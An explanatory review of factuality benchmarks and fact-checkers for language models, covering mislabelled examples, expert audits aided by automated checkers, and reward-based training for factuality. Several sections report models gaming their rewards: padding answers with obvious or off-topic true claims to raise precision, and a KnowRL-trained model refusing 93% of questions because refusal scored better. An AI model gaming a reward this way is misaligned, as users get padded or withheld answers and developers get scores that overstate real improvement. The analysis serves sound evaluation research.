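1. Four models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, judged every example and explained their verdicts. At least one model disagreed with the human label on 40% of the examples.
2. GPT-4o-mini rated the explanations on three points: whether they covered every part of the statement, whether the reasoning matched the verdict, and whether each step was sound. Only examples that passed on all three went forward, which left 344.
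3. Two researchers read each of the 344. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

Each example took about four minutes to review. The two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the examples at first, so the team rechecked cases where one of them might have made a mistake. After this, they counted 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and 68 real model errors. When a model disputed a label and gave a convincing explanation, the model was clearly wrong only 20% of the time.

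Wrong labels made up 6.7% of the full set and ambiguous examples 9.1%. The corrections reduced "not supported" labels from about 870 to 693 and slightly increased "supported" ones. Most of the wrong labels must therefore have been "not supported", perhaps because the original annotators overlooked a passage in a long document.

Seo and colleagues warn against applying the combined figure of 16% to the original datasets, because they had already used a model to remove about 42% of the statements. Most of the removed statements were too vague to check, such as "The band will be inducted anyway." The original datasets therefore probably contain more ambiguity than the filtered set.

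### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples by their main cause:

| Kind | Share | Statement | What the document contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Terry Richardson is a famous fashion photographer | A description of a photographer called Richardson, with no first name |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The betting company Paddy Power apologised for a tweet | A spokesperson's comment that it was a joke and "no offense was meant" |
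| Knowledge | 20.1% | The Araona language has the Spanish ñ | A table with the phonetic symbol for that sound, but no mention of ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The average American man weighs around 198 pounds | An average of 197.9 pounds |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these categories. The last example in the table hardly seems ambiguous, since "around 198" is a fair description of 197.9. An example could count as ambiguous even if only one of the two readers saw something debatable, so some of the 159 may be mislabeled rather than ambiguous.

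The prompt partly determines how strictly a model judges ambiguous statements. GPT-4o accepted about 85% of them when given only instructions, but about 62% when the prompt also included nine worked examples. Worked examples also improved nearly every model's score on the unambiguous statements.

### How cleaning the labels changed the ranking

Seo and colleagues put the ambiguous examples in a set called GrayFacts. The other 1,590, with the wrong labels corrected, became ClearFacts. The table shows the top five verifiers' macro-F1 before and after this cleaning. MiniCheck here is a larger version with 7 billion parameters, and none of the models had worked examples:

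| Verifier | Score before | Rank before | Score on ClearFacts | Rank on ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |

MiniCheck's fall from second place to fifth makes its decline look larger than it is, because only half a point separates fourth place from sixth on ClearFacts. The comparison with OpenAI's o1 is more convincing, because MiniCheck went from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 points behind.

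Part of that change may come from how the team chose examples to reread. A label could change only if one of the four large models gave a different verdict, so the corrections favour verdicts that large models tend to give. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but o1 is closely related to o3-mini and its verdicts probably differ from many of the same labels.

The same selection probably explains why o1 scored only 9.4 on GrayFacts against the original labels, while MiniCheck came first with 30.9. An example could enter GrayFacts only if a large model's verdict had differed from its label, so similar models were bound to score badly there and to benefit when those examples were removed. A fairer comparison would also have involved rereading the labels that differed from MiniCheck's verdicts. Seo and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the datasets differ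 in how they label ambiguous cases.

The cleaning suggests that bad labels can make verifiers look worse than they are. On the full ExpertQA dataset, GPT-4 and an earlier MiniCheck did little better than guessing. On the ExpertQA examples in ClearFacts, the larger MiniCheck scored 78.8 and o1 scored 83.8. The two tests used different models and measures, and ClearFacts leaves out the vaguest statements, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better labels.

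### Specialists working alone

Better-qualified annotators don't solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Bench, they tested their PhD-level specialists by hiding 143 claims with known answers among the sentences to label. They made 120 of these false by altering sentences from the research reports. In one, they changed the share of bacterial cells carrying a resistance gene from "about one per 1,000" to one in every 300. In another, they swapped the findings of two papers. The other 23 were true sentences, each with a narrow claim and a citation.

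The specialists were working on reports in their own fields and knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Even so, they judged only 60.8% of the planted claims correctly when they worked alone.

Huang and colleagues then had them review the verdicts of automated checkers, using a procedure called audit-then-score. Suppose a specialist has labelled a sentence as supported because Maria Lund's study of ice ridges seems to confirm that the ridges double the drag on ships:

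1. A checker judges the sentence. It finds that the study reports a 40% increase and returns "contradictory".
2. Because this differs from the existing label, the checker submits its verdict with its evidence and reasoning.
3. An auditor, here the same specialist, compares this argument with the reason for the existing label, and accepts the new verdict only if its argument is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and the checker's score is its agreement with that version.

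The specialists went through three rounds, each with a stronger checker:

| Stage | Checker under audit | Planted claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | None | 60.8% |
| Round 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| Round 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | About 86% |
| Round 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

Auditing was also much cheaper than the original labelling. The three rounds together took about a third of the specialists' total time.

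#### Who corrected whom

Huang and colleagues recorded whether the specialist and the checker were right about each planted claim, and whether the specialist was right after the audit. The percentages match the results of the first round:

| Specialist at first | Checker | Specialist afterwards | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
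| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The specialists changed their minds in 32 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the checker was right. They didn't simply defer to the checker, since they kept their verdict in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and it was wrong.

The checker alone judged 73% of the claims correctly, so the specialist and the checker together did better than either alone. But the study had no group that took a second look without a checker's argument, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

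### What the 60.8% measures

The 60.8% measures the specialists' accuracy on the planted claims, not on ordinary ones. By design, 83.9% of the planted claims were false, whereas the specialists' final labels mark only 27% of the ordinary test claims as unsupported. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored higher on the planted claims than the specialists did alone or after the first audit.

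A score of 60.8% means 87 correct verdicts out of 143. The specialists caught 64 of the 120 false claims if they accepted all 23 true ones, and 87 if they rejected all 23. They therefore caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, probably nearer the lower figure.

Their accuracy on ordinary claims could have been much higher. If they accepted 90% of the true planted claims, they must have caught about 55% of the false ones. With the same rates on ordinary claims, they would have been about 81% accurate. This is only a rough illustration, because natural errors may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

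The improvement from auditing holds up regardless of how the correct verdicts divide between true and false claims. After the third round, the specialists had 130 correct verdicts. At most 23 of these could be for true claims, so the specialists caught at least 107 of the 120 false claims, or 89%. Before the audits, they had caught at most 73%.

The study is therefore good evidence that specialists working alone miss many errors in research reports and that a checker's arguments help find them, but much weaker evidence that specialists are bad at judging claims in general.

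### Re-audits of older benchmarks

Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on three older benchmarks and examined the cases where it disagreed with the labels:

| Benchmark | Claims tested | Disagreements | Agreement with original labels | Estimated accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 188 | 29 | 84.6% | 94.7% |
| Factcheck-Bench | 200 | 36 | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| ExpertQA | 200 | 90 | 55.0% | No single figure |

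Some SciFact labels look wrong. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer is labeled true. The study it is based on found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but estimated that carriers of a rare mutation had about twice the odds of breast cancer, with a wide margin of error. Another label, about the safety of ADHD medication, matches the study it came from but conflicts with later research.

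The estimate of 94.7% still rests on very few cases. In 12 of the 29 disagreements, the evidence supplied with the claim did not justify its label. Experts could settle only 10 of the other 17, preferring the checker's argument in four and SciFact's in six. Huang and colleagues therefore counted the checker as right in 40% of all 17, and also in all 12 cases where the evidence did not justify the label. But a label can be right even when its supplied evidence is poor. If the only disagreements counted as correct were the four that experts decided for the checker, its accuracy would be 86.7%.

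Huang and colleagues themselves judged the 36 Factcheck-Bench claims on which the checker and the labels disagreed, and they attribute 32 of the disagreements to problems with the labels. For example, the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy is labeled false. If the checker were right on all 32, its accuracy would be 98%. The published 93.0% corresponds to it being right on only 22, perhaps because some of the 32 claims are ambiguous. For instance, the claim that the retailer Lawson dates from 1975 is true of the Japanese company but not of the American dairy store it was named after.

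On ExpertQA, 14 of the disputed sentences weren't factual claims. Experts reviewed 30 of the others without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the checker on 28. This is the strongest of the three results. However, the experts were allowed to use language models, so their verdicts may not be fully independent of the checker's.

In all three re-audits, as in SAFE's comparison with freelancers, nobody reviewed the cases where the checker and the label agreed. If 5% of the SciFact verdicts that matched the label were wrong, the estimate of 94.7% would fall to about 90%.

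### Labels from automatic methods

To avoid the cost of human labels, some researchers have software compare each answer with a short reference answer. This can mislabel correct answers that include details missing from the reference. Suppose the question is who won the Strand Medal in 1988 and the reference is "Maria Lund". The answer "Maria Lund, who was born in Oslo" is correct, but a method that requires the reference to support everything in the answer will label it false because the reference doesn't mention Oslo.

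Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how often this happens. One person labelled 900 short answers from three small models, marking an answer as false only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false specific detail. A second person independently labelled 300 of them and agreed on 90.3%, with a kappa of 0.81.

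Seven language models then labelled the same answers with different prompts. The strict prompt defined any claim that the reference didn't support as an error. The revised prompt explained that a detail missing from the reference is not an error unless it is false. The table gives totals for four of the seven:

| Model giving the labels | Strict prompt: correct answers flagged | Strict prompt: false answers missed | Revised prompt: correct answers flagged | Revised prompt: false answers missed |
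|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about three quarters of the correct answers. A more capable model doesn't fix this, because GPT-5.4 was following the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied the same instructions more loosely, which brought it closer to the human labels. The revised prompt helped most of the models, but Llama 3 8B, the weakest, became too lenient and missed most of the false answers.

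A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another did even worse, flagging about 94% of the correct answers. To test the cause further, Valjakka and colleagues removed the added details from answers, and the strict criterion then flagged 23.2% of the correct ones, down from 52.9%.

The study covers only short answers and uses one person's labels as the standard. Long answers contain many more details that a short reference would leave out, so strict labels could be even less accurate for them. Strict labels are still appropriate for testing whether a summary is supported by its source.

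### Whether model challenges bias the labels

Letting models challenge labels could bias a benchmark towards those models' tendencies. In audit-then-score, an accepted change always replaces the old label with the checker's verdict, so an audit can raise that checker's score but never lower it. If an accepted change is wrong, other checkers that make the same mistake also score higher.

A verdict can be wrong even when its explanation is convincing. All 68 real model errors that Seo and colleagues found had passed the three automatic tests of reasoning. In one, o3-mini concluded that a council vote was unanimous because the transcript included the words "motion carries". The specialists in the DeepFact study also accepted a few wrong arguments, though they rejected most.

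Huang and colleagues plan several safeguards:

- They will use the planted claims to check whether the labels are getting worse.
- Experts will re-audit the benchmark once changes affect more than 5% of its verdicts.
- Each version will have a public record of its changes, and published scores must name the version.

These measures make changes visible and reversible, but the planted claims are a poor test of whether the benchmark is drifting towards rejecting too many claims. Five out of six planted claims are false, so a benchmark that drifted this way could do better on them. Adding more true planted claims would fix this. The safeguard matters more because Huang and colleagues intend to use models as auditors for most future updates.

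The rule for starting an audit also favours the current leader. A new checker can challenge the labels only if it does better on the planted claims than the current benchmark. SAFE and VeriScore didn't qualify, so they never challenged a label.

An auditor, however fair, can only correct labels that someone disputes. After the first round of the DeepFact study, the specialists were still wrong about 28 planted claims. On 16 of these, the specialist and the checker had both been wrong from the start, so the checker didn't challenge the label. Later rounds with stronger checkers reduced the total to 13. Using different checkers therefore helps, but it can't reveal an error that they all share.

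The remedy is to reread a random sample of the undisputed labels as well. Seo and colleagues left 1,405 examples unread. Two people could each read the same 200 of them in about 13 hours, at four minutes per example. If they found no wrong labels, the error rate among the unread examples would probably be below 1.5%. If they found six, the unread examples would contain roughly 42 wrong labels, in addition to the 117 already corrected.

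## Using factuality scores to compare and train models

Developers and researchers mostly use factuality scores to rank models, by averaging the scores over a fixed set of prompts, or to train a model, by using each score as a reward. Training is a harder test of the checker than ranking, because the model gradually learns whatever raises the score, including tricks that make its answers worse.

### Ranking models on fixed prompts

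The ranking depends on the prompts. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by researchers at Meta, includes VeriScore precision for two models from 2024 on several prompt sets:

| Prompt set | Contents | Qwen 2.5 32B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 250 questions about specific objects, written by GPT-4 | 73.6% | 75.0% |
| FActScore biographies | 183 requests for a person's biography | 26.5% | 39.8% |
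| FactBench, hardest tier | 532 requests from real chats, filtered to find ones that lead to errors | 62.2% | 62.9% |
| FACTORY, hard part | Difficult questions that people have checked | 22.6% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek V3 leads by 13 points on biographies, but the two models are nearly tied on FACTORY. In 2024, Song and colleagues tested 16 models and found that a model's score on one kind of task doesn't necessarily predict its score on another.

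Readers may also prefer answers with lower precision. Averaged over six prompt sets, Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ 32B had a precision of 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. But GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time. QwQ's answers contained more errors, but also more supported claims (27 per answer, compared with 22).

### What developers publish

OpenAI's figures come from its grading model with web access. The table combines OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for GPT-5, with later figures from the GPT-5.2 system card, as reported by the news site Aigazine:

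| Model | Published with | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-5 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5 Thinking appears in both the earlier and the later figures. In the later figures, its share of incorrect claims is a quarter as high, but its share of answers with a major error is about one and a half times as high. The prompts, the grader, the definition of an error or the model itself must have changed, so the figures can't support a comparison between o3 and GPT-5.2, though they can support one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

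These models are now old. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI published relative improvements, which can't be converted into the percentages above. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because graders, datasets and other details change. It also corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, 19 days after publication because of a misconfiguration.

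Anthropic divides the problem differently, testing factual hallucinations separately from "input hallucinations", according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview. Readers therefore can't use these figures to rank the two companies' models.

Sites that collect scores don't solve this. LLM Stats' *LongFact Objects* leaderboard lists only GPT-5, with a score of 0.008 out of 1. That is probably an error rate of 0.8% that someone entered as an accuracy score.

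### Turning a checker into a reward

The Meta researchers used VeriScore to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and a program gave each one a reward. Training then made the answers with above-average rewards for that prompt more likely. VeriScore is normally too slow for this, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut the scoring time to under five seconds per answer.

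The October 2026 reproduction study calls this method FactGRPO. If an answer has *T* claims, of which the evidence supports *S*, its reward is:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

The first term is close to factual precision. The second rewards detail. The third is meant to keep answers relevant. In it, *J* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

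The researchers tried several combinations and averaged the results over six prompt sets. GPT-4o compared the answers with the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
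| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision also had the lowest preference rate. Its answers included more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers chose precision and relevance, without the detail term, for their main model. This reward can still favour padding. The original answer about Maria Lund has four supported claims out of five, which gives a precision term of 4/6, or 0.67, and a reward of 0.77 with the relevance bonus. Adding five supported claims such as "Oslo is a city" would raise the precision term to 9/11, or 0.82, so the padded answer would score higher even if it lost the bonus.

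The final test extracted and judged claims with different models from those used in training, so the trained model is less likely to have merely learned what one verifier accepts. But both versions of VeriScore accept true claims that are off topic. The preference test partly guards against this, although it also relies on a model, and no people checked the results.

#### Other ways to train on factuality

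*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that needs no web search during training. The reward combines a checklist of facts with a model that estimates whether claims are true. Off-topic claims can't help an answer cover more of the checklist, but they could still raise the share of its claims that count as true.

Luo and colleagues tested VeriScore as a reward on four models. Average F1 rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 for Qwen3-14B, but fell by about half a point for the two smaller Qwen3 models.

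Their own method uses VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. The model then learns to write these labels itself and to base its answer on the reliable steps. This raised Llama's F1 to 71.8 and improved all three Qwen3 models. However, VeriScore produced both the training labels and the test scores, so some of the gain could come from the models learning to write answers that VeriScore scores highly.

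### Core, an early remedy for padding

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can easily learn to exploit factual precision. They trained GPT-2, a much weaker model than the others here, to write obvious facts about people. Its biographies got a FActScore of 82.2%, while ordinary biographies by Mistral 7B got 54.0%.

Their remedy, Core, selects claims before the verifier judges them:

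1. A model splits the answer into claims as usual.
2. Another model estimates how likely each claim is, given only facts that hold for any subject of that kind, such as "this is a person". The claim's weight is −log *P*, where *P* is this probability. A claim with a probability of 0.98 has a weight of 0.02, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 4.6.
3. Software chooses the claims with the highest total weight, on the condition that no chosen claim implies another. It also requires a minimum share of them to follow from the text they came from.
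4. The verifier judges only the chosen claims.

For an answer about Lund, Core should drop "Maria Lund is a person" as too obvious. It should keep "Maria Lund won the Strand Medal in 1988" and drop "Maria Lund won the Strand Medal", because the longer claim implies it.

Jiang and colleagues tested Core on ordinary biographies and on ones by models trained to cheat:

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
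|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Core removes the advantage of padding. It also slightly lowered the scores of ordinary biographies and had a larger effect on ordinary medical answers, whose SAFE score fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues had no human labels for these texts, so the test shows that Core penalises padding but not that the new scores are more accurate.

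Core's basic version also wouldn't catch the facts about immigration law, because they are specific and don't repeat one another. Catching them requires a relevance check, which can be added to Core as an extra factor in the weights.

### The 2026 reproduction of five training methods

In October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reported the first independent reproduction of five methods for training models to be more factual. Its researchers first repeated each method in a setup as close to the original as they could manage:

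| Method | What it rewards | Published result | Reproduced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Long answers with higher precision | 47.9 FActScore on biographies | 54.2 |
| FactAlign | Long answers and single sentences that score well with SAFE | F1@100 rises by 24.8 points | Falls by 2.6 points |
| KnowRL | Correct short answers, with credit for refusing | Accuracy on short questions rises from 1.9% to 4.6% | Rises from 2.0% to 5.7% |
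| FactGRPO | The formula above | Biography precision rises from 25.9% to 47.1% | Rises from 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH | Short answers that fit what the model seems to know | Precision rises by 1.2 points | Rises by 0.3 points |

None of the five reproduced completely. FLAME's biographies scored higher than the published ones, but its developers had also claimed that the training didn't make answers less helpful. In the reproduction, a judge preferred FLAME to standard training only 37.7% of the time, compared with the published 51.2%.

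FactAlign's result depends on the training data. The model its developers released beat its starting point by 2.7 points. The retrained version did worse, but the researchers who retrained it had left out a set of general training data, and the developers had also seen a slight loss without that data.

KnowRL's accuracy gain is misleading because it counts only the questions the model tries to answer. After training, the share of questions the model refused rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine out of 500 to two. The reward helps explain how this can happen. A correct answer scores 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and a refusal scores 1. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds.

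#### The common benchmark

The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and scored all the results with VeriScore. They used biography prompts and Alpaca-Fact, a set of general requests for factual information:

| Model | Supported claims per biography | Biography precision | Biography F1@20, relevant claims only | Alpaca-Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 0.325 | 61.8% |
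| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 0.324 | 62.1% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 0.326 | 59.8% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1% | 0.291 | 58.2% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 0.342 | 62.4% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 | 10.1% |

"Untrained" means without any of the five methods. FAITH has the highest biography precision because it answers in about three words. Apart from that artefact, the only significant gain was FactGRPO's 0.017 increase in F1 after an extra filter removed irrelevant claims. That gain was no longer significant when *K*, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, rose from 20 to 23.

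Two methods also reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It fell from 41.6% to 23.1% with FactGRPO and to 17.0% with FAITH.

#### What the result can and can't rule out

The common benchmark used one model with 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. The researchers trained each method only once, using small add-on modules instead of adjusting the whole model. Training was generally shorter than the original developers' and lasted 400 steps for FactGRPO, about 11% of the published number. The researchers also had to replace parts that the developers hadn't released, and only one of the five teams had replied to their questions.

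The study is therefore strong evidence against expecting a quick gain from these methods, but weak evidence about FactGRPO at full scale. Luo and colleagues, however, got a clear improvement from a VeriScore reward on a version of the same Llama model. But their score doesn't filter out irrelevant claims, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement was useful.

The study also contains examples of padding. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Its answer about Alexandre Hohagen explained the origins of his first name and surname, and scored 0.75. Both answers came from a run without the relevance term, but that term could have added only 0.1 to the score of a better answer.

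The examples show that padding raises the reward, but not that training increased padding. Filtering removed 1.4 supported claims per biography from the untrained model's answers and 1.1 from FactGRPO's. On Alpaca-Fact, it removed 4.0 and 4.4, respectively. After so little training, FactGRPO padded its answers about as much as the model it started from. Meta's own experiments, in which precision rose while the preference rate fell, provide better evidence that training causes padding.

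### How much the measurement itself can change a score

The researchers also tested how much scores depend on the way people measure them. Several choices mattered more than any of the training methods:

| Change | Effect | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact | Precision with and without the filter |
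| Use Wikipedia instead of web search | Biography precision falls by about 20 points, and the ranking changes | The evidence source and its date |
| Change *K* from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's biography F1 falls from 0.44 to 0.33 | *K*, and the number of claims per answer |
| Leave out answers with no claims instead of scoring them zero | FAITH's Alpaca-Fact precision rises from 10% to 78% | Refusals and answers with no claims |
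| Extract the claims again | Fewer than half of the answers yield an identical list | The variation between repeated runs |
| Use LongFact prompts regenerated in 2026 | The same model's score shifts by about 19 points | The exact version of the prompts |

The first row covers the methods that write long answers. Changing the source of evidence affects comparisons even within one study. FactGRPO and FLAME scored below the untrained model when the evidence came from web search, but above it when the evidence came from Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

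#### The audit of 300 claims

Two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. They judged that 24 were not claims, such as song titles that VeriScore had extracted and accepted. VeriScore's labels matched theirs on 84% of the claims where the two agreed about the evidence, but this figure leaves out the claims that people found hardest to agree on. Its labels matched one researcher's 80% of the time and the other's 75%, about as often as the two researchers' labels matched each other (78%).

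VeriScore's mistakes were lopsided. Where the two researchers agreed, it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these rates held for all claims, the untrained model's biography precision would be:

0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35 = 0.57

This estimate is far above the measured 35%, but it is rough, because the sample contained equal numbers of claims with each combination of labels and the rates come from the clearer cases. Still, it suggests that VeriScore can greatly understate how much of an answer its evidence supports. Using VeriScore as a reward will also penalise some well-supported claims, and a model may learn to leave them out.

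The relevance filter had a similar weakness. Nearly all (99%) of the claims it kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. The drops of 4 to 15 points are therefore upper limits on how much irrelevant claims inflate precision.

### Reporting a comparison

A single percentage is not enough to support a claim that one model is more factual than another. A more useful report on the untrained Llama model would include the number of claims VeriScore extracted per biography (27.6, over 490 prompts), the number it found web support for (12.0), and the precision (35.1%, or 28.3% with relevant claims only). It would also include the names of the models that extracted and judged the claims.

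A comparison of models' factuality scores should use the same prompts, settings and evidence for every model. Like any test of a checker, it also needs a margin of error and a human-labelled sample from each model.

If a checker supplied the reward during training, a higher score from that checker is weak evidence that the model improved. The developer should also test the model with a different checker and evidence source, and have people compare the answers for relevance and usefulness. Several training runs would show whether a gain is larger than the variation between runs, which the reproduction didn't measure.
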